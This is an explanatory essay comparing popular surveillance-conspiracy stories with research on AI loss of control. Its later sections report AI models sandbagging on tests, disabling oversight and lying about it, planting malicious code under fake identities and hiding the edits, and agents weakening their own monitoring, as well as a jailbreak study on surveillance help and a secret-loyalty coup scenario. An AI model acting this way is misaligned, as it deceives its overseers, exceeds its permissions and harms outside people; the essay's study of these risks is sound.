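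Opting out may not stop a smart TV from sending data. *Automatic content recognition on smart TVs and manufacturers' answers to 17 questions* (2026) reports measurements by Northeastern University in which Samsung, Roku and Vizio sets kept sending what looked like ACR data after the user had opted out. The data was encrypted, so nobody outside the companies could confirm what it contained. *One LG TV mapped 38 devices on the network* (Rijo, 2026) describes a set that detected 38 other devices in the home and produced 4 gigabytes of fingerprints a month for a dataset that advertisers already use.

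American regulators have acted over other devices as well.

| Device | What the Federal Trade Commission alleged | What the settlement required |
|---|---|---|
| Ring doorbells and indoor cameras, 2023 | Staff could watch customers' private videos, and one employee viewed thousands of recordings of at least 81 women | $5.8 million, deletion of material derived from the videos, and new privacy controls |
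| General Motors cars, 2025 | The company recorded drivers' locations as often as every three seconds and sold location and driving data, which insurers used to set prices or refuse cover | No such data to consumer reporting agencies for five years |

The car case comes closest to the fear in the combined stories, because a machine in daily use sent out data about its owner, and the owner's insurance premium rose as a result. The motive was evidently money.

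Governments can also obtain data held by companies. Ring told a US senator in 2022 that it had given police footage 11 times that year without the owners' consent, under an exception for emergencies. The US Supreme Court ruled in 2018 that police generally need a warrant to get a person's past phone locations from a network operator, but several federal agencies have bought similar data from brokers without a warrant. Advisers to the US intelligence chief warned in a report released in 2023 that the information on sale covers nearly everyone. Lawmakers could close this gap in the law without proof of a plot.

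Buyers and sellers of data do not always know who they are tracking. *Tracking The Trackers* (2026) examined commercial tracking on the US Army's networks, using a method that probably undercounts it. If companies were collecting all this data for the state, they would have little reason to track its soldiers.

### What AI changes

For most of the last century, the main limit on surveillance was labour. An analyst who spends 30 seconds on each post would need about four working years to read a million posts, while a language model can read them in hours. AI can also link records that do not quite match, such as "J. Smith" in one file and "Smith, John" in another, and search unlabelled video for a red jacket.

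The savings come with mistakes. Suppose 100 of those million posts are real threats, and a program catches 90 of them but wrongly flags one in every thousand of the rest. It will produce about 1,000 false alarms, so only about 8 percent of the posts it flags will be real threats. Someone still has to either check the list or act on it with those errors included.

Some powerful searches need little AI. In May 2025 a sheriff's officer in Texas searched more than 83,000 plate-reading cameras across the United States for a woman who had had an abortion. Most of the cameras belonged to other police forces, but thousands of agencies had bought theirs from the same company, Flock Safety, whose software let one officer search them together. The sheriff said that the woman's family feared for her safety, but records that emerged later showed that deputies had opened a death investigation.

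A chatbot might help people build such systems. Hussain and Vincent (2026), in *ChatGPT as a Surveillance Assistant?*, put 110 requests to the free public version of ChatGPT between March and May 2026. Half the requests were plainly worded, and the other half used *jailbreaks*, wording meant to get round a chatbot's restrictions, such as by presenting the request as fiction. One researcher judged whether each answer gave substantial help.

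| Kind of request | Answered with substantial help |
|---|---|
| Combining several methods, such as cameras and social scoring | 11 of 12 |
| Planning cameras, sensors and checkpoints | 12 of 15 |
| Profiling or locating individuals | 12 of 17 |
| Inferring private facts, such as health or politics | 11 of 16 |
| Writing monitoring software | 11 of 17 |
| Designing automated monitoring | 8 of 15 |
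| Disinformation and censorship | 8 of 18 |

ChatGPT helped with 73 of the 110, or 66 percent. Plain requests succeeded 60 percent of the time and jailbreaks 73 percent. In a few cases ChatGPT refused but then supplied usable code.

These figures apply only to this set of requests and are not a general rate. The researchers developed the requests by trial and error and built the jailbreaks on approaches that had already worked. They did not compare the answers with web search results, and they accept that much of the material is probably available in scattered form. They worry that a chatbot gathers it together and answers follow-up questions, which would help a beginner more than an expert.

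One answer outlined a system that could restrict a person's travel and suspend their financial services once they crossed a set threshold. That answer is not evidence of a real plan, and neither is a chatbot's account of what central banks intend. Hussain and Vincent cite better evidence of misuse. In February 2025, OpenAI banned accounts that had used ChatGPT to debug a social media monitoring tool, which was meant to send reports on human rights protests to the Chinese authorities.

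Authorities in democracies also monitor critics. Sledge and Biddle (2026) obtained a confidential bulletin for their Intercept article *Philly Cops Admit That They're Tracking "First Amendment Activity" Critical of AI*. It came from the Philadelphia police department's *fusion center*, an office where American police and federal agencies share intelligence. Staff there had reviewed online posts against AI data centres and concluded that violent extremists were likely interested in attacking the centres. Their evidence included a user who wanted to "burn down" data centres, a Facebook meme and references to the anti-robot movement in the novel *Dune*. The staff admitted "a lack of specific information" about any plans in the area, yet they listed "disruptive First Amendment activity", meaning protest and speech that the constitution protects, as a sign of risk.

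People who say that the authorities watch critics of AI are therefore right in this case. The centre also sent its warning to police agencies across the country, so a weak inference in one city could affect how officers elsewhere see a local planning dispute. But the staff were reading public posts, which police could do long before language models existed. The bulletin concerned the safety of buildings and does not connect the monitoring to money or travel.

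### The British identity scheme that collapsed

Britain's recent digital identity scheme is a useful test of the stories because it was compulsory at first. In September 2025 Keir Starmer, then prime minister, announced a digital ID that people would need in order to prove their right to work. Almost three million people signed a petition against it.

By January 2026 the government no longer planned to make workers hold the new ID, but still insisted on digital checks, according to Full Fact's *Digital ID* (2026). In March it consulted on a voluntary version stored on a phone. In July, Andy Burnham's spokesperson said Burnham would drop the national scheme and spend the money elsewhere, two days before he took over from Starmer, according to New Vision's *UK's next PM scraps digital ID scheme* (2026).

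Dunlop and Rutter, in *Andy Burnham's ID card surprise is very unsurprising*, doubt there was any money to move, because nobody had funded the plan. Writing for the Institute for Government, a think tank, they say Starmer's office developed it in secret, apparently because it was in a hurry for a measure against irregular migration. They add that nobody explained why employers who ignore paper documents would check digital ones. Starmer's office did plan compulsory digital identity in secret, much as the stories suppose, but the plan collapsed within ten months.

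Some of the digital identity system remains. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 gives a legal basis to the rules for private companies that verify identity, and 47 companies were on the official register in June 2026, according to the National Audit Office's *Managing digital identity* (2026). Pubs and shops in England and Wales may now accept digital proof of age for alcohol (McConvey, 2026, *UK pubs can legally accept digital ID for age assurance*), but they do not have to.

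Employers must still check everyone's right to work. British and Irish citizens can show a passport, but most other people have to generate a code from an online Home Office record. Whether these workers can take a job already depends on a government database, and an error in it can leave them without one. Liberty, a civil-liberties group, similarly argues in *Digital ID* (2026) that many of the abandoned scheme's aims continue in electronic visas and other identity programmes.

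Stories in which officials use a digital ID to control all of a person's life tend to merge three problems that the National Audit Office, which audits public spending, treats separately. A digital ID solves only the first, *verification*, which establishes that a man is the John Smith he says he is. *Matching* finds the right John Smith in one department's files. *Linking* connects that file to the files other departments hold on him, perhaps as "J. Smith" or "Smith J.J.", under different numbers.

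Britain uses separate identification numbers for health, tax, benefits, driving and education. More than 45 million people have registered for the NHS login and over 13 million have used the government's general login, but the two are not connected. The auditors regard this separation as an obstacle to better services. It also unintentionally protects people, and linking the records would remove that protection.

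Digital identity systems can be designed to preserve some privacy. Austria gives each branch of government a different identifier for the same person, so that officials cannot simply match their files. A phone credential can prove that its holder is over 18 without revealing a date of birth. The European Union requires every member state to offer a digital identity wallet by the end of 2026, although citizens do not have to use one. Whether they can keep refusing in practice will depend on how many services continue to accept paper documents.

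### When a health code turned red

China's health codes came much closer to the system in the stories. From February 2020, apps gave people a green, yellow or red code based on information such as their travel, contacts and test results. Guards and scanners checked the code at stations, offices and shops. People with a green code could enter, but a red code usually meant quarantine. Cities and provinces ran their own versions, and residents often could not find out why their code had changed colour.

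In April 2022 several small rural banks in Henan province stopped customers from withdrawing their savings, in a fraud that affected hundreds of thousands of people. In June, depositors who travelled to the provincial capital, Zhengzhou, to demand their money found that their health codes had turned red, though some had recently tested negative. The same happened to depositors who had stayed at home and scanned the city's code from a picture someone sent them.

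The city's own investigators found that officials had given red codes to 1,317 depositors, and five people were punished. The officials had used a public health system to stop a protest, as critics of such systems had warned could happen. They did this a little over two years after the codes appeared and without a digital currency, and nothing in the published findings suggests that an AI made the decision.

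The case is weaker evidence of central planning. Local officials misused a tool to contain a local scandal, and state media and higher authorities criticised them for it. The party may have objected mainly to the embarrassment, since it kept the power. Most places stopped checking the codes in December 2022, when China abandoned its zero-Covid policy after nationwide protests.

Democracies restricted movement as well, and some of their rules were severe.

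| Place | What the rules did | When they ended |
|---|---|---|
| England | Banned leaving home without a "reasonable excuse", with fines | The last stay-at-home rule in March 2021, and compulsory self-isolation in February 2022 |
| France | Required a vaccine pass for restaurants and long-distance trains | March 2022 |
| Australia | Stopped citizens from leaving the country without permission | November 2021 for vaccinated people, and April 2022 for the emergency powers behind the ban |
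| European Union | Set up a common Covid certificate for crossing borders | June 2023 |

Police enforced most of these rules by stopping people and asking questions, and they made mistakes. English prosecutors reviewed the first 44 cases under the Coronavirus Act and found every charge was wrong. Officials also found new uses for pandemic data. Police in Western Australia obtained check-in app records during a murder investigation, although the government had told the public the data was for contact tracing. Parliament then banned the practice. Singapore's government admitted in January 2021 that its police could use contact-tracing data, and responded with a law limiting this to serious crimes.

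The restrictions lapsed, which counts against the claim that governments intended them to be permanent, but most of the powers behind them remain. England's lockdown rested largely on a 1984 public health act that is still in force, and the World Health Organization took over the EU certificate's technology in 2023. A government could bring back similar rules faster next time. That is a good reason to want stronger parliamentary votes and fixed end dates, but it does not show that ministers acted in bad faith in 2020.

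### Oxford's six traffic filters

The claim that governments are preparing "climate lockdowns" combines the memory of lockdown rules with an idea from urban planning, the *15-minute city*, where residents can reach shops, schools and a doctor within 15 minutes on foot or by bicycle. Carlos Moreno, a professor in Paris, proposed it in 2016. His proposal is about where services are located and includes no rule against travelling further.

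People confused two separate policies in Oxford. The city council included 15-minute neighbourhoods in a draft local plan. In November 2022, Oxfordshire County Council approved a trial of six traffic filters, points on busy roads where cameras read number plates and the council fines drivers who pass without a permit. Oxford residents could get permits for 100 days a year. Buses, bicycles, taxis and pedestrians could pass freely, and drivers without a permit could reach every part of the city by another route, usually the ring road.

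Within days, a website called Vision News claimed that the council would lock residents into six zones to save the planet. The actual plan was for six filters and a fine for using a particular road, not confinement. The psychologist Jordan Peterson denounced "tyrannical bureaucrats" to millions of followers at the end of December, and about 2,000 people protested in Oxford the following February.

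A 2021 report by the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, a think tank that studies extremism and disinformation, traced the spread of the phrase "climate lockdown". The economist Mariana Mazzucato used it in a September 2020 essay that urged governments to act early so that they would never need such measures. Opponents of climate policy and believers in the Great Reset plot then circulated the phrase as if she were proposing lockdowns. In March 2021 *The Guardian* added to the confusion with a headline about needing a "global lockdown every two years". The study was about cutting emissions by as much as the pandemic had, and the newspaper changed the headline.

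Oxford's story had a ready-made name and an audience that had recently lived under stay-at-home orders. The plan also included cameras, permits and fines. A resident could reasonably object to the annual limit, the longer drive or the storage of number plates, and some local businesses did object. But the claim that the council would confine people to their neighbourhoods was false. The county later postponed the filters because rail works had closed a main road, and in October 2025 it introduced a temporary £5 daily charge at the same six places. Drivers who pay can pass as often as they like.

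### What would show a single plan?

Secret, coordinated surveillance has happened. In 2013 Edward Snowden, a contractor for the US National Security Agency, leaked documents showing that the agency collected Americans' phone records in bulk and shared intercepted data with its Five Eyes partners. People who had suspected such surveillance were right. The evidence was court orders, internal slides and budgets that named programmes, and officials then confirmed the main facts. Congress ended the bulk collection of phone records in 2015.

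An integrated system of control also exists in one region, Xinjiang. Chinese police there use a platform that links identity cards to physical characteristics and searches for behaviour the state considers suspicious, according to earlier research summarised by Hussain and Vincent. Human Rights Watch reverse-engineered the police app in 2019 and published what the app recorded. The Chinese government built this brutal system to control a population it already policed.

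A worldwide plan would leave similar traces, such as orders that several governments or companies followed, contracts for joining their databases, payments that funded the plan, or insiders who described its purpose and could prove their role. A common technical standard is not enough to show such a plan. International bodies openly publish standards for digital passports and driving licences so that a scanner in one country can read a document from another. These standards could still make it easier for a future abuse to spread.

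No document or witness of this kind has shown a plan to combine household devices, digital identity, lockdowns and digital money. The known cases mostly show organisations acting for their own reasons and often against each other. Texas sued Samsung, a new British prime minister cancelled the previous one's identity scheme, and Zhengzhou punished its own officials. The claim that a perfect conspiracy would hide its traces and stage its quarrels can't be tested, because no finding could count against it.

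The record does show a great deal of surveillance by many agencies and firms, though it is much stricter in some places than others and their databases are often poorly connected. The gaps between those databases protect people only until someone connects them. The Texas officer who searched 83,000 cameras could do so without any shared plan among their owners, because the owners had all bought the same product.

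## What do researchers mean by losing control of AI?

Researchers who write about losing control of AI mostly worry about systems that nobody commands, whereas someone was in charge of the cameras, health codes and phone records described in the last section.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), written for governments by more than 100 experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, uses "loss of control" only for cases where regaining control would be impossible or extremely costly. A chatbot that insults a customer does not qualify. According to the report, a system would need abilities that could defeat human oversight, a tendency to use them that way, and a setting that gave it the opportunity. The setting includes how important the connected systems are (financial systems are one example), what the AI can reach, and what it has permission to do, such as start payments.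 The bank customers who gave AI agents their passwords in October therefore supplied some of the opportunity, but an agent that pays bills with a borrowed login may have neither the ability nor the tendency to defeat human oversight.

Other researchers use a broader definition than Bengio's team, which concentrates on *active* loss of control, in which AI systems undermine oversight. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) also includes *passive* loss of control, in which people rely on AI so heavily that they no longer decide much for themselves. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) goes further and argues that enough disruption would make people lose control even if no AI gained it. For example, if faulty trading programs brought down the payment system, no person or AI would be in charge of it. People who tell the combined story usually assume that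 when the public loses control, someone else must have taken it.

### From a training score to a takeover

The best-known argument about active loss of control has five steps. It starts with *agents*, systems that make plans and carry them out. Joseph Carlsmith (2021), a philosopher then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, examined the argument in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* He considers agents that outperform the best humans at work that brings power, such as scientific research, military strategy or persuasion, and that can predict the effects of gaining or losing power. The agents need not be conscious. In Bengio's report, "deception" means only behaviour that systematically produces false beliefs in others.

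The second step concerns training, in which developers adjust a modern AI system until its outputs score well on some measure, rather than writing its goals line by line. The measure may not capture what they want, a problem researchers call *goal misspecification*. In one experiment cited in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, researchers trained AI systems on people's feedback about their answers. The systems got better at convincing people that the answers were correct, but the answers did not become more accurate.

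Even a good measure can leave it unclear which goal an AI has learned. Another team trained an agent to collect a coin that was always in the same place. When the team moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot. Getting the coin and going to that spot had earned identical scores in training, so the team could not tell from the scores which goal the agent had learned. Researchers call this problem *goal misgeneralisation*.

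In the third step, a wrong goal leads to a struggle over power. Suppose an AI system manages a firm's investments and has learned to increase the balance of one account. It can do this better with more money, more computers and more influence over the people who set its limits, and it can't do this at all if someone switches it off. It therefore has a reason to gather resources and resist shutdown, even if it does not hate people. Carlsmith calls such reasons *instrumental*, because power is a means to the system's goal, as it would be to almost any other goal. He contrasts these systems with nuclear contamination, which is hard to clean up but does not resist the cleanup.

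This step is less convincing for systems with short-term goals. A program that only has to translate the current page gains little from acquiring a data centre. Carlsmith also thinks developers could plausibly remove much of the problem by selecting strongly against any observable power-seeking during training.

But developers can only select against behaviour they see. The fourth step in the argument is that a capable system may behave differently when someone is checking. Leading models now regularly recognise test questions as tests. In some experiments, models scored lower than usual on ability tests after researchers told them high scores would lead to restrictions. In another experiment, models that had been told to achieve a goal "at all costs" disabled a simulated oversight mechanism and then made false statements about it. That instruction practically invited the behaviour, so the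 experiment shows what the models could do more than what they would normally do. Punishing bad behaviour does not reliably help, because a model may learn to evade the monitor instead of behaving well.

The last step in the argument is that a failure could become a catastrophe. Developers can usually repair a single failure, and a frightening one may make everybody more careful. But Carlsmith worries about competition. If making a system safe is expensive or reduces its performance, careless developers gain an advantage, and careful ones come under pressure to follow. A misaligned system might also behave well for a long time after its release, until resistance was likely to succeed. If many such systems were doing important work, people might no longer be able to correct them.

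### Six premises and a 5 percent estimate

Carlsmith split the argument into six premises about the period to 2070 and gave each a probability, assuming the earlier ones were true. Multiplying the probabilities gives the chance that all six premises are true.

| Premise, by 2070 | Probability, given the earlier premises | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build such agents | 65% | 65% |
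| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| Safe versions are much harder to build than unsafe ones that still look attractive to use | 40% | 21% |
| Some of them seek power in unintended ways and do more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| The result is an existential catastrophe, meaning the destruction of humanity's long-term potential | 95% | 5.1% |

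The third and fifth premises lower the overall probability most. The third is that unsafe systems will be both easier to build than safe ones and tempting to use. The fifth is that the world could not recover after $1 trillion of damage, though Carlsmith thought it more likely than not that it could.

He asked readers to hold the numbers "very lightly". When he tried low and high values for the premises, the result ranged from about 1 percent to about 40 percent. A long list of premises can also make an estimate too low, because people are reluctant to give any premise a very high probability. Catastrophe could also happen in ways the list does not cover, so he would have added a percentage point or two. He noted that the estimate might instead be too high, because very specific pictures of the future are usually wrong and he mostly discussed the subject with people who were already worried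 about it.

In May 2022 Carlsmith added a note that his estimate had risen above 10 percent. The note does not include new figures for the premises, but raising the first two to 100 percent and leaving the other four unchanged gives about 10 percent, which shows how such a rise could happen. The original figures predate ChatGPT and are best read as an early attempt to show where people disagree, not as a forecast for 2026.

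### When institutions stop needing people

The misalignment argument depends on machines working against their operators. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that people could lose control even if each system did what its owner asked.

Some researchers observe that economies and governments serve people for two reasons. People deliberately steer them, for example by voting or by choosing what to buy, and these institutions have never been able to run without people. In the United States, consumer spending is about 70 percent of the economy, and about 60 percent of national output pays for labour. If AI could do nearly all of the work, institutions' dependence on people would weaken in stages.

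1. Firms give AI more of their work, including decisions about hiring and investment. Firms that insist on human oversight are slower and lose business.
2. Wages fall as a share of the economy. Households have relatively less to spend, so companies have less reason to make what they want.
3. Governments collect more of their tax from AI profits and less from workers. They then have less reason to educate citizens or to give them a say.
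4. Police forces and armies replace people with machines, and officers who might have refused an order are no longer there.
5. Companies and governments use the power they have gained to change laws and public opinion, which makes the other changes harder to reverse.

In the milder outcome, people are richer than today but have little influence on what happens. In the worst, AI businesses outbid people for land and energy until they struggle to afford necessities. Kulveit and colleagues say that neither outcome requires a deliberate scheme by people or by AI. For example, a company might replace its accountants with AI just to lower its costs.

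Their best historical evidence comes from *rentier states*, which live on income such as oil revenue and depend less on taxing their citizens. Such governments can often buy the loyalty of the elite and the army and ignore everyone else. But Norway has enormous oil revenues and is still a democracy, probably because it had strong democratic institutions before it found the oil. Pensioners in many countries also keep a great deal of political influence without working. These cases suggest that people can keep power after their labour stops mattering, but they are not decisive, because Norway still needs its workers and pensioners live among people who work.

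*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of gradual scenarios, points out that they all assume AI keeps advancing without interruption while people steadily lose power. Mass unemployment could interrupt this process by bringing governments to power that restrict AI, or by ruining the customers whose money pays for its development.

Kulveit and colleagues see a danger in the obvious remedy for lost wages, which is to tax AI profits and pay everyone an income. Citizens who used to finance the state would now depend on it, giving the state leverage over them. The popular stories contain a similar fear, and Australia's welfare card showed that a government can attach conditions to the money it gives out. In the combined story, however, officials create the dependence on purpose, while Kulveit and colleagues describe how a government might create it while trying to help.

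### Taking power without an army's consent

A third argument does involve people who want to seize power. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), published by the research organisation Forethought, Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar apply the idea of AI-enabled power concentration to coups. Some coups have failed because people refused orders. When hardliners tried to take over the Soviet Union in August 1991, elite troops would not storm the Russian parliament building, and the attempt collapsed within three days.

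Davidson and colleagues describe three ways in which a small group could use AI to take power.

- **Open loyalty to one leader.** A head of government replaces staff with AI systems that obey that person and not the law. Since the systems do the work, the leader can ignore officials who object.
- **Secret loyalty.** Someone at an AI company trains a model to serve their interests while it appears to serve its users. If the government later uses the model in its army, the person who trained it may control the army's machines.
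- **Exclusive access.** A few people control AI that is much better than anyone else's at strategy, hacking or weapons design, and they use it before others can catch up.

The secret route is the most speculative, but some experimental evidence supports it. Researchers have trained models to give false information and found that the behaviour persisted despite safety measures, according to the International AI Safety Report. This shows that a hidden tendency can survive in a model, but it falls far short of showing that an agent could plan a coup without being noticed.

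A coup of this kind also requires the armed forces to hand real power to machines before anyone has checked them thoroughly. Commanders may be unwilling, and rivals at home and abroad would have their own AI. A leader who already commands a loyal army might need less help from AI than the argument implies. The danger is greatest if one group gets far ahead or if governments automate in a hurry.

The plotters in this argument might well act in secret, but they could be a handful of people in one company or government. Davidson and colleagues warn about what such people could do in the future. They do not claim that a plot is already under way, or that one has run the world for decades.

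*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) likewise treats takeover by AI and takeover by whoever controls it as separate dangers, and suggests that preventing the first would not prevent the second.

### What money and surveillance have to do with it

None of the three arguments depends on a digital currency. Money and surveillance appear in all three, but they play different roles than in the popular stories.

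| Argument | Role of money | Role of surveillance | Main remedies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misalignment | A resource that an AI system could gather and use | People monitor AI systems as a safeguard | Better training and testing, live monitoring, narrow permissions |
| Gradual disempowerment | Wages and taxes give people influence, which they could lose | Governments could stop protests before they grow | Measures of human influence, human control of important decisions, taxes on AI income |
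| AI-enabled coups | Pays for the computers that a small group would need | Could help plotters find and isolate opponents | AI that refuses to help with coups, checks for hidden loyalties, shared access |

In the first row, the machines are under surveillance, which reverses the usual picture. In the other two, surveillance helps whoever already has power. Control of payments would help too, but the Canadian account freezes show that plotters who ran the government could get it through ordinary banks.

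The academic paper closest to the popular fear is an older one. In *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor*, Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen (2022) argue that AI that already existed could make a catastrophe more likely without directly causing one. One of their examples is surveillance, since facial recognition and predictive policing shift power from citizens to the state. They present this as a hypothesis and trace possible causes and effects, but don't estimate how much the risk rises.

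The remedies can conflict. To prevent a coup, *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* recommends spreading data centres and chip production across democratic countries and giving many parties access to the best AI. But Carlsmith's argument suggests that the more developers there are, the more likely one of them is to release an unsafe system. Concentrating AI in a few closely supervised companies would reduce that danger but make a coup more likely. Someone who believed in a single takeover plan would miss this tradeoff, because every safeguard against the planners would seem to make people safer.

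Kulveit and colleagues propose tracking how much of the economy and of public decision-making AI controls, requiring human oversight of critical decisions, and restricting the assets AI systems may own. But they expect companies and countries to evade rules that cost them money, and they regard most limits on AI's influence as stopgaps. They write that nobody has a plausible concrete plan for stopping the process.

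### What AI agents did in 2026

In February 2026 Bengio's team concluded that AI systems showed early signs of the abilities needed for loss of control, but that these abilities were not advanced enough to make it possible. In the laboratory, models had tried to deceive testers and evade oversight in simple ways, but had usually failed or been caught. Agents still consistently failed at longer tasks, but the length of task they could complete had doubled about every seven months since 2019, so conclusions like this one go out of date quickly.

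Five months later the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, found a more serious case in its own laboratory. AISI's *Incident Report*, published in August, describes an exercise in which agents had to solve a hacking challenge on a simulated network. Staff ran it 122 times with seven models. They left internet access on and switched off the developers' filters against cyber misuse to measure the models' full abilities.

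In ten of the runs, agents went beyond the exercise and acted against real people and organisations. AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In the worst case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and used invented identities to pressure its maintainer. When someone publicly challenged the code, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless. The maintainer rejected the code, and AISI has found no resulting harm.

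Nobody had told the agent to deceive anyone. According to AISI, it kept looking for ways to finish a very hard task, and some of these involved deceiving people. This resembles the third step of the misalignment argument, in which a system does something harmful because it serves another purpose. But the purpose here was the assigned task, and the case does not show that the agent had a hidden long-term goal or wanted power.

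Several features of the exercise limit what can be concluded from it:

- In some runs a faulty prompt led the agent to believe that it could not succeed within the rules. Agents also broke out of the task in runs where they had what they needed, so the fault is only part of the explanation.
- The instructions did not specifically forbid the agents to use the internet against outsiders or to manipulate people.
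- AISI could not tell when the agents took the situation to be real and when they took it for a test.
- One agent left public messages that later agents found and used. The runs were therefore not independent, and the share of Mythos 5 runs with such actions, apparently 9 of 43, is not a reliable rate.

AISI returned to the case on 23 October in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*. Its researchers replayed the scenario and told the model that the target was a real person with no part in the exercise. The attack rate did not fall, even though the model often said such an attack would be harmful when asked separately. This weakens the explanation that the model mistook real people for fictional ones. Newer Claude models attacked less often, but they also said more often that they were being tested, so it is hard to know how much of the improvement would remain outside a test.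 Anthropic called the conduct "a severe form of dishonesty" in *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

None of this was loss of control in the sense used in Bengio's report. Staff stopped every run within an hour of the first alert, and no agent tried to break out of the protected environment that separated it from AISI's other systems. But the behaviour had begun three days before that alert, which came from general security monitoring. AISI admits that in several cases the margin between failure and success was narrow and depended on human vigilance.

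OpenAI had published 19 cases from its own work by 16 October, most of them from May or June, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026). In one, an agent breached a data portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that the breach happened in June and the government did not hear of it until September. The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident unacceptable.

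ABC News reported in *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) that OpenAI's agents had treated routine instructions as permission to weaken its safety monitoring, and that one of them falsely denied it. OpenAI thought this might be "benign" persistence with a task but had no satisfying explanation.

These disclosures are useful because a company has little reason to invent embarrassing failures. They cannot show how common the failures are, since OpenAI chooses what to publish and does not report how many tasks its agents completed safely. The *Singapore Consensus* describes the overall evidence similarly: researchers have seen AI systems use particular abilities that undermine control, but have not shown that current systems could cause a full loss of control.

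The incidents make one element of Hohmann's article more believable, namely that an AI agent can attack an outside computer system that nobody told it to attack. The incidents do not involve a plan to abolish cash. AISI advises the public to keep up ordinary security and check outside code carefully.

### Why the experts disagree

Some researchers expect a takeover within a few years, and others think the idea is implausible. Survey results in the field depend on the question asked.

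A team at University College London asked AI researchers in more than 90 countries, "What worries you most about AI?" Karanam reports the results in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, based on 3,718 answers that the team read and sorted by hand.

| Worry | Share of answers |
|---|---|
| Malicious use | 10.6% |
| Misuse | 9.9% |
| Misinformation | 8.8% |
| Jobs | 7.1% |
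| Alignment and control | 4.0% |
| Privacy | 4.0% |
| Power concentration | 3.9% |
| Existential risk | 3.4% |

The figures support Karanam's conclusion that researchers are mostly not preoccupied with extinction, but they do not show that researchers consider it unlikely. Someone who fears fraud most, because it is happening now, may also think there is a 10 percent chance of a catastrophe later. Karanam does not give a response rate, so it is also unclear how well the respondents represent the field.

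In a 2023 survey, published as *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Katja Grace and colleagues asked about probability instead. Researchers who had published at leading AI conferences gave a median 5 percent chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power. About 15 percent of the people contacted took part. Both results can be true, because the outcome people worry about most is often not the worst one they consider possible.

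Paul Christiano, who helped develop methods for training AI from human feedback, is among the most alarmed. In November 2026 he told an audience in Toronto that he saw "a high risk of an AI takeover" within three years, according to Forbes Australia's *"Sock puppets"* (2026). His reason is the second step of the misalignment argument, that training rewards models for high scores rather than for helping people, and that they are learning to cheat the grading. Kulveit and colleagues cite an earlier essay, from 2019, in which he argued that sudden disempowerment was unlikely and described a slow catastrophe in which AI makes people better at getting whatever they can measure.

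Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan (2026) take a different view in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, also from November. They expect AI to transform society and to keep improving quickly, but think people and organisations will set the pace of its effects. A hospital has to change its procedures, train its staff and settle who is liable before it can hand decisions to an AI system, however capable the system is. They also see a widening gap between AI's performance on tasks where a computer can check the answer and on open-ended tasks. They take seriously the possibility that AI will automate AI research, but do not assume that this leads to superintelligence.

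Much of this disagreement is about how easily AI could turn ability into power. If AI gains power mainly through jobs that institutions choose to give it, slow institutions leave time to notice and correct problems. Their slowness would also delay gradual disempowerment, although Kulveit and colleagues would reply that organisations that wait lose out to competitors. If a system could gain power without permission, a hospital's caution would offer little protection. The AISI case is some evidence for the second possibility, because the agents acted from inside a testing laboratory before any customer had adopted them in that form. It is also some evidence for the first, because an attentive person with the authority to refuse was enough to stop the worst attempt.

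Governments have to act before researchers settle the question. Bengio's report calls this an "evidence dilemma", because rules made too early may be useless or harmful, but waiting for conclusive evidence may mean acting too late. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan favour reforming institutions and making society more resilient, which they call the most neglected defence against AI risks. Christiano's three-year timetable leaves less time for such reforms.

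## How can a risk argument be told from a conspiracy theory?

Hohmann believes that powerful people are hiding a plan, and some AI researchers believe that a model may behave well only while someone is watching. Because both beliefs are about concealment, the people who hold them can easily explain a lack of visible evidence. Some experiments support the researchers, but readers need a way to compare the two beliefs without simply trusting whoever has better credentials. Philosophers have argued for decades about when to believe that somebody is hiding a plot, which is part of this problem.

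### Is a general suspicion of conspiracy theories justified?

In *The Open Society and Its Enemies*, the philosopher Karl Popper attacked what he called "the conspiracy theory of society". People who hold it explain a war or a shortage by finding the group that wanted and planned it. Popper objected that plans rarely work out as intended and that much of social life consists of side effects. For example, someone who urgently wants to buy a house does not want prices to rise, but helps to push them up by entering the market.

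When Nigeria's central bank launched the eNaira, hardly anyone used it. The argument for gradual disempowerment is mostly about side effects. For example, a company that replaces its accountants with AI can weaken people's votes without trying to.

Pigden (1995), in *Popper Revisited Or What Is Wrong with Conspiracy Theories?*, accepts Popper's argument but replies that nobody holds the theory it refutes. Even politicians who see plots everywhere try to stop them, so they must think that plots can fail. Real plots are also common. Elizabeth I's reign alone included the Ridolfi, Throckmorton and Babington plots, and although the Babington plot failed, a historian could hardly explain the execution of Mary, Queen of Scots, without it. Popper's defenders answer that he was criticising a method in social science and never meant that belief in a particular plot is naive, and if they are right,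 Popper and Pigden barely disagree.

Pigden also worries that officials can use the label "conspiracy theory" to avoid answering questions. In a 1986 trial in Australia over the memoirs of a former British intelligence officer, the lawyer Malcolm Turnbull suggested that the British government had quietly let a friendly author publish similar secrets. Robert Armstrong, Britain's most senior civil servant, called this "a very ingenious conspiracy theory" and said it was untrue. Pigden thinks Turnbull was probably right.

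Keeley (1999), in *Of Conspiracy Theories*, looked for a feature that would separate bad conspiracy theories from good ones. The theories he distrusts contradict an official account, allege wicked intentions, connect events that seem unrelated, and involve closely guarded secrets. They also rely on *errant data*, facts that the official account leaves out or cannot accommodate. But Watergate and the Iran-Contra affair have all these features too, so none of them is enough to identify a bad theory, even in combination.

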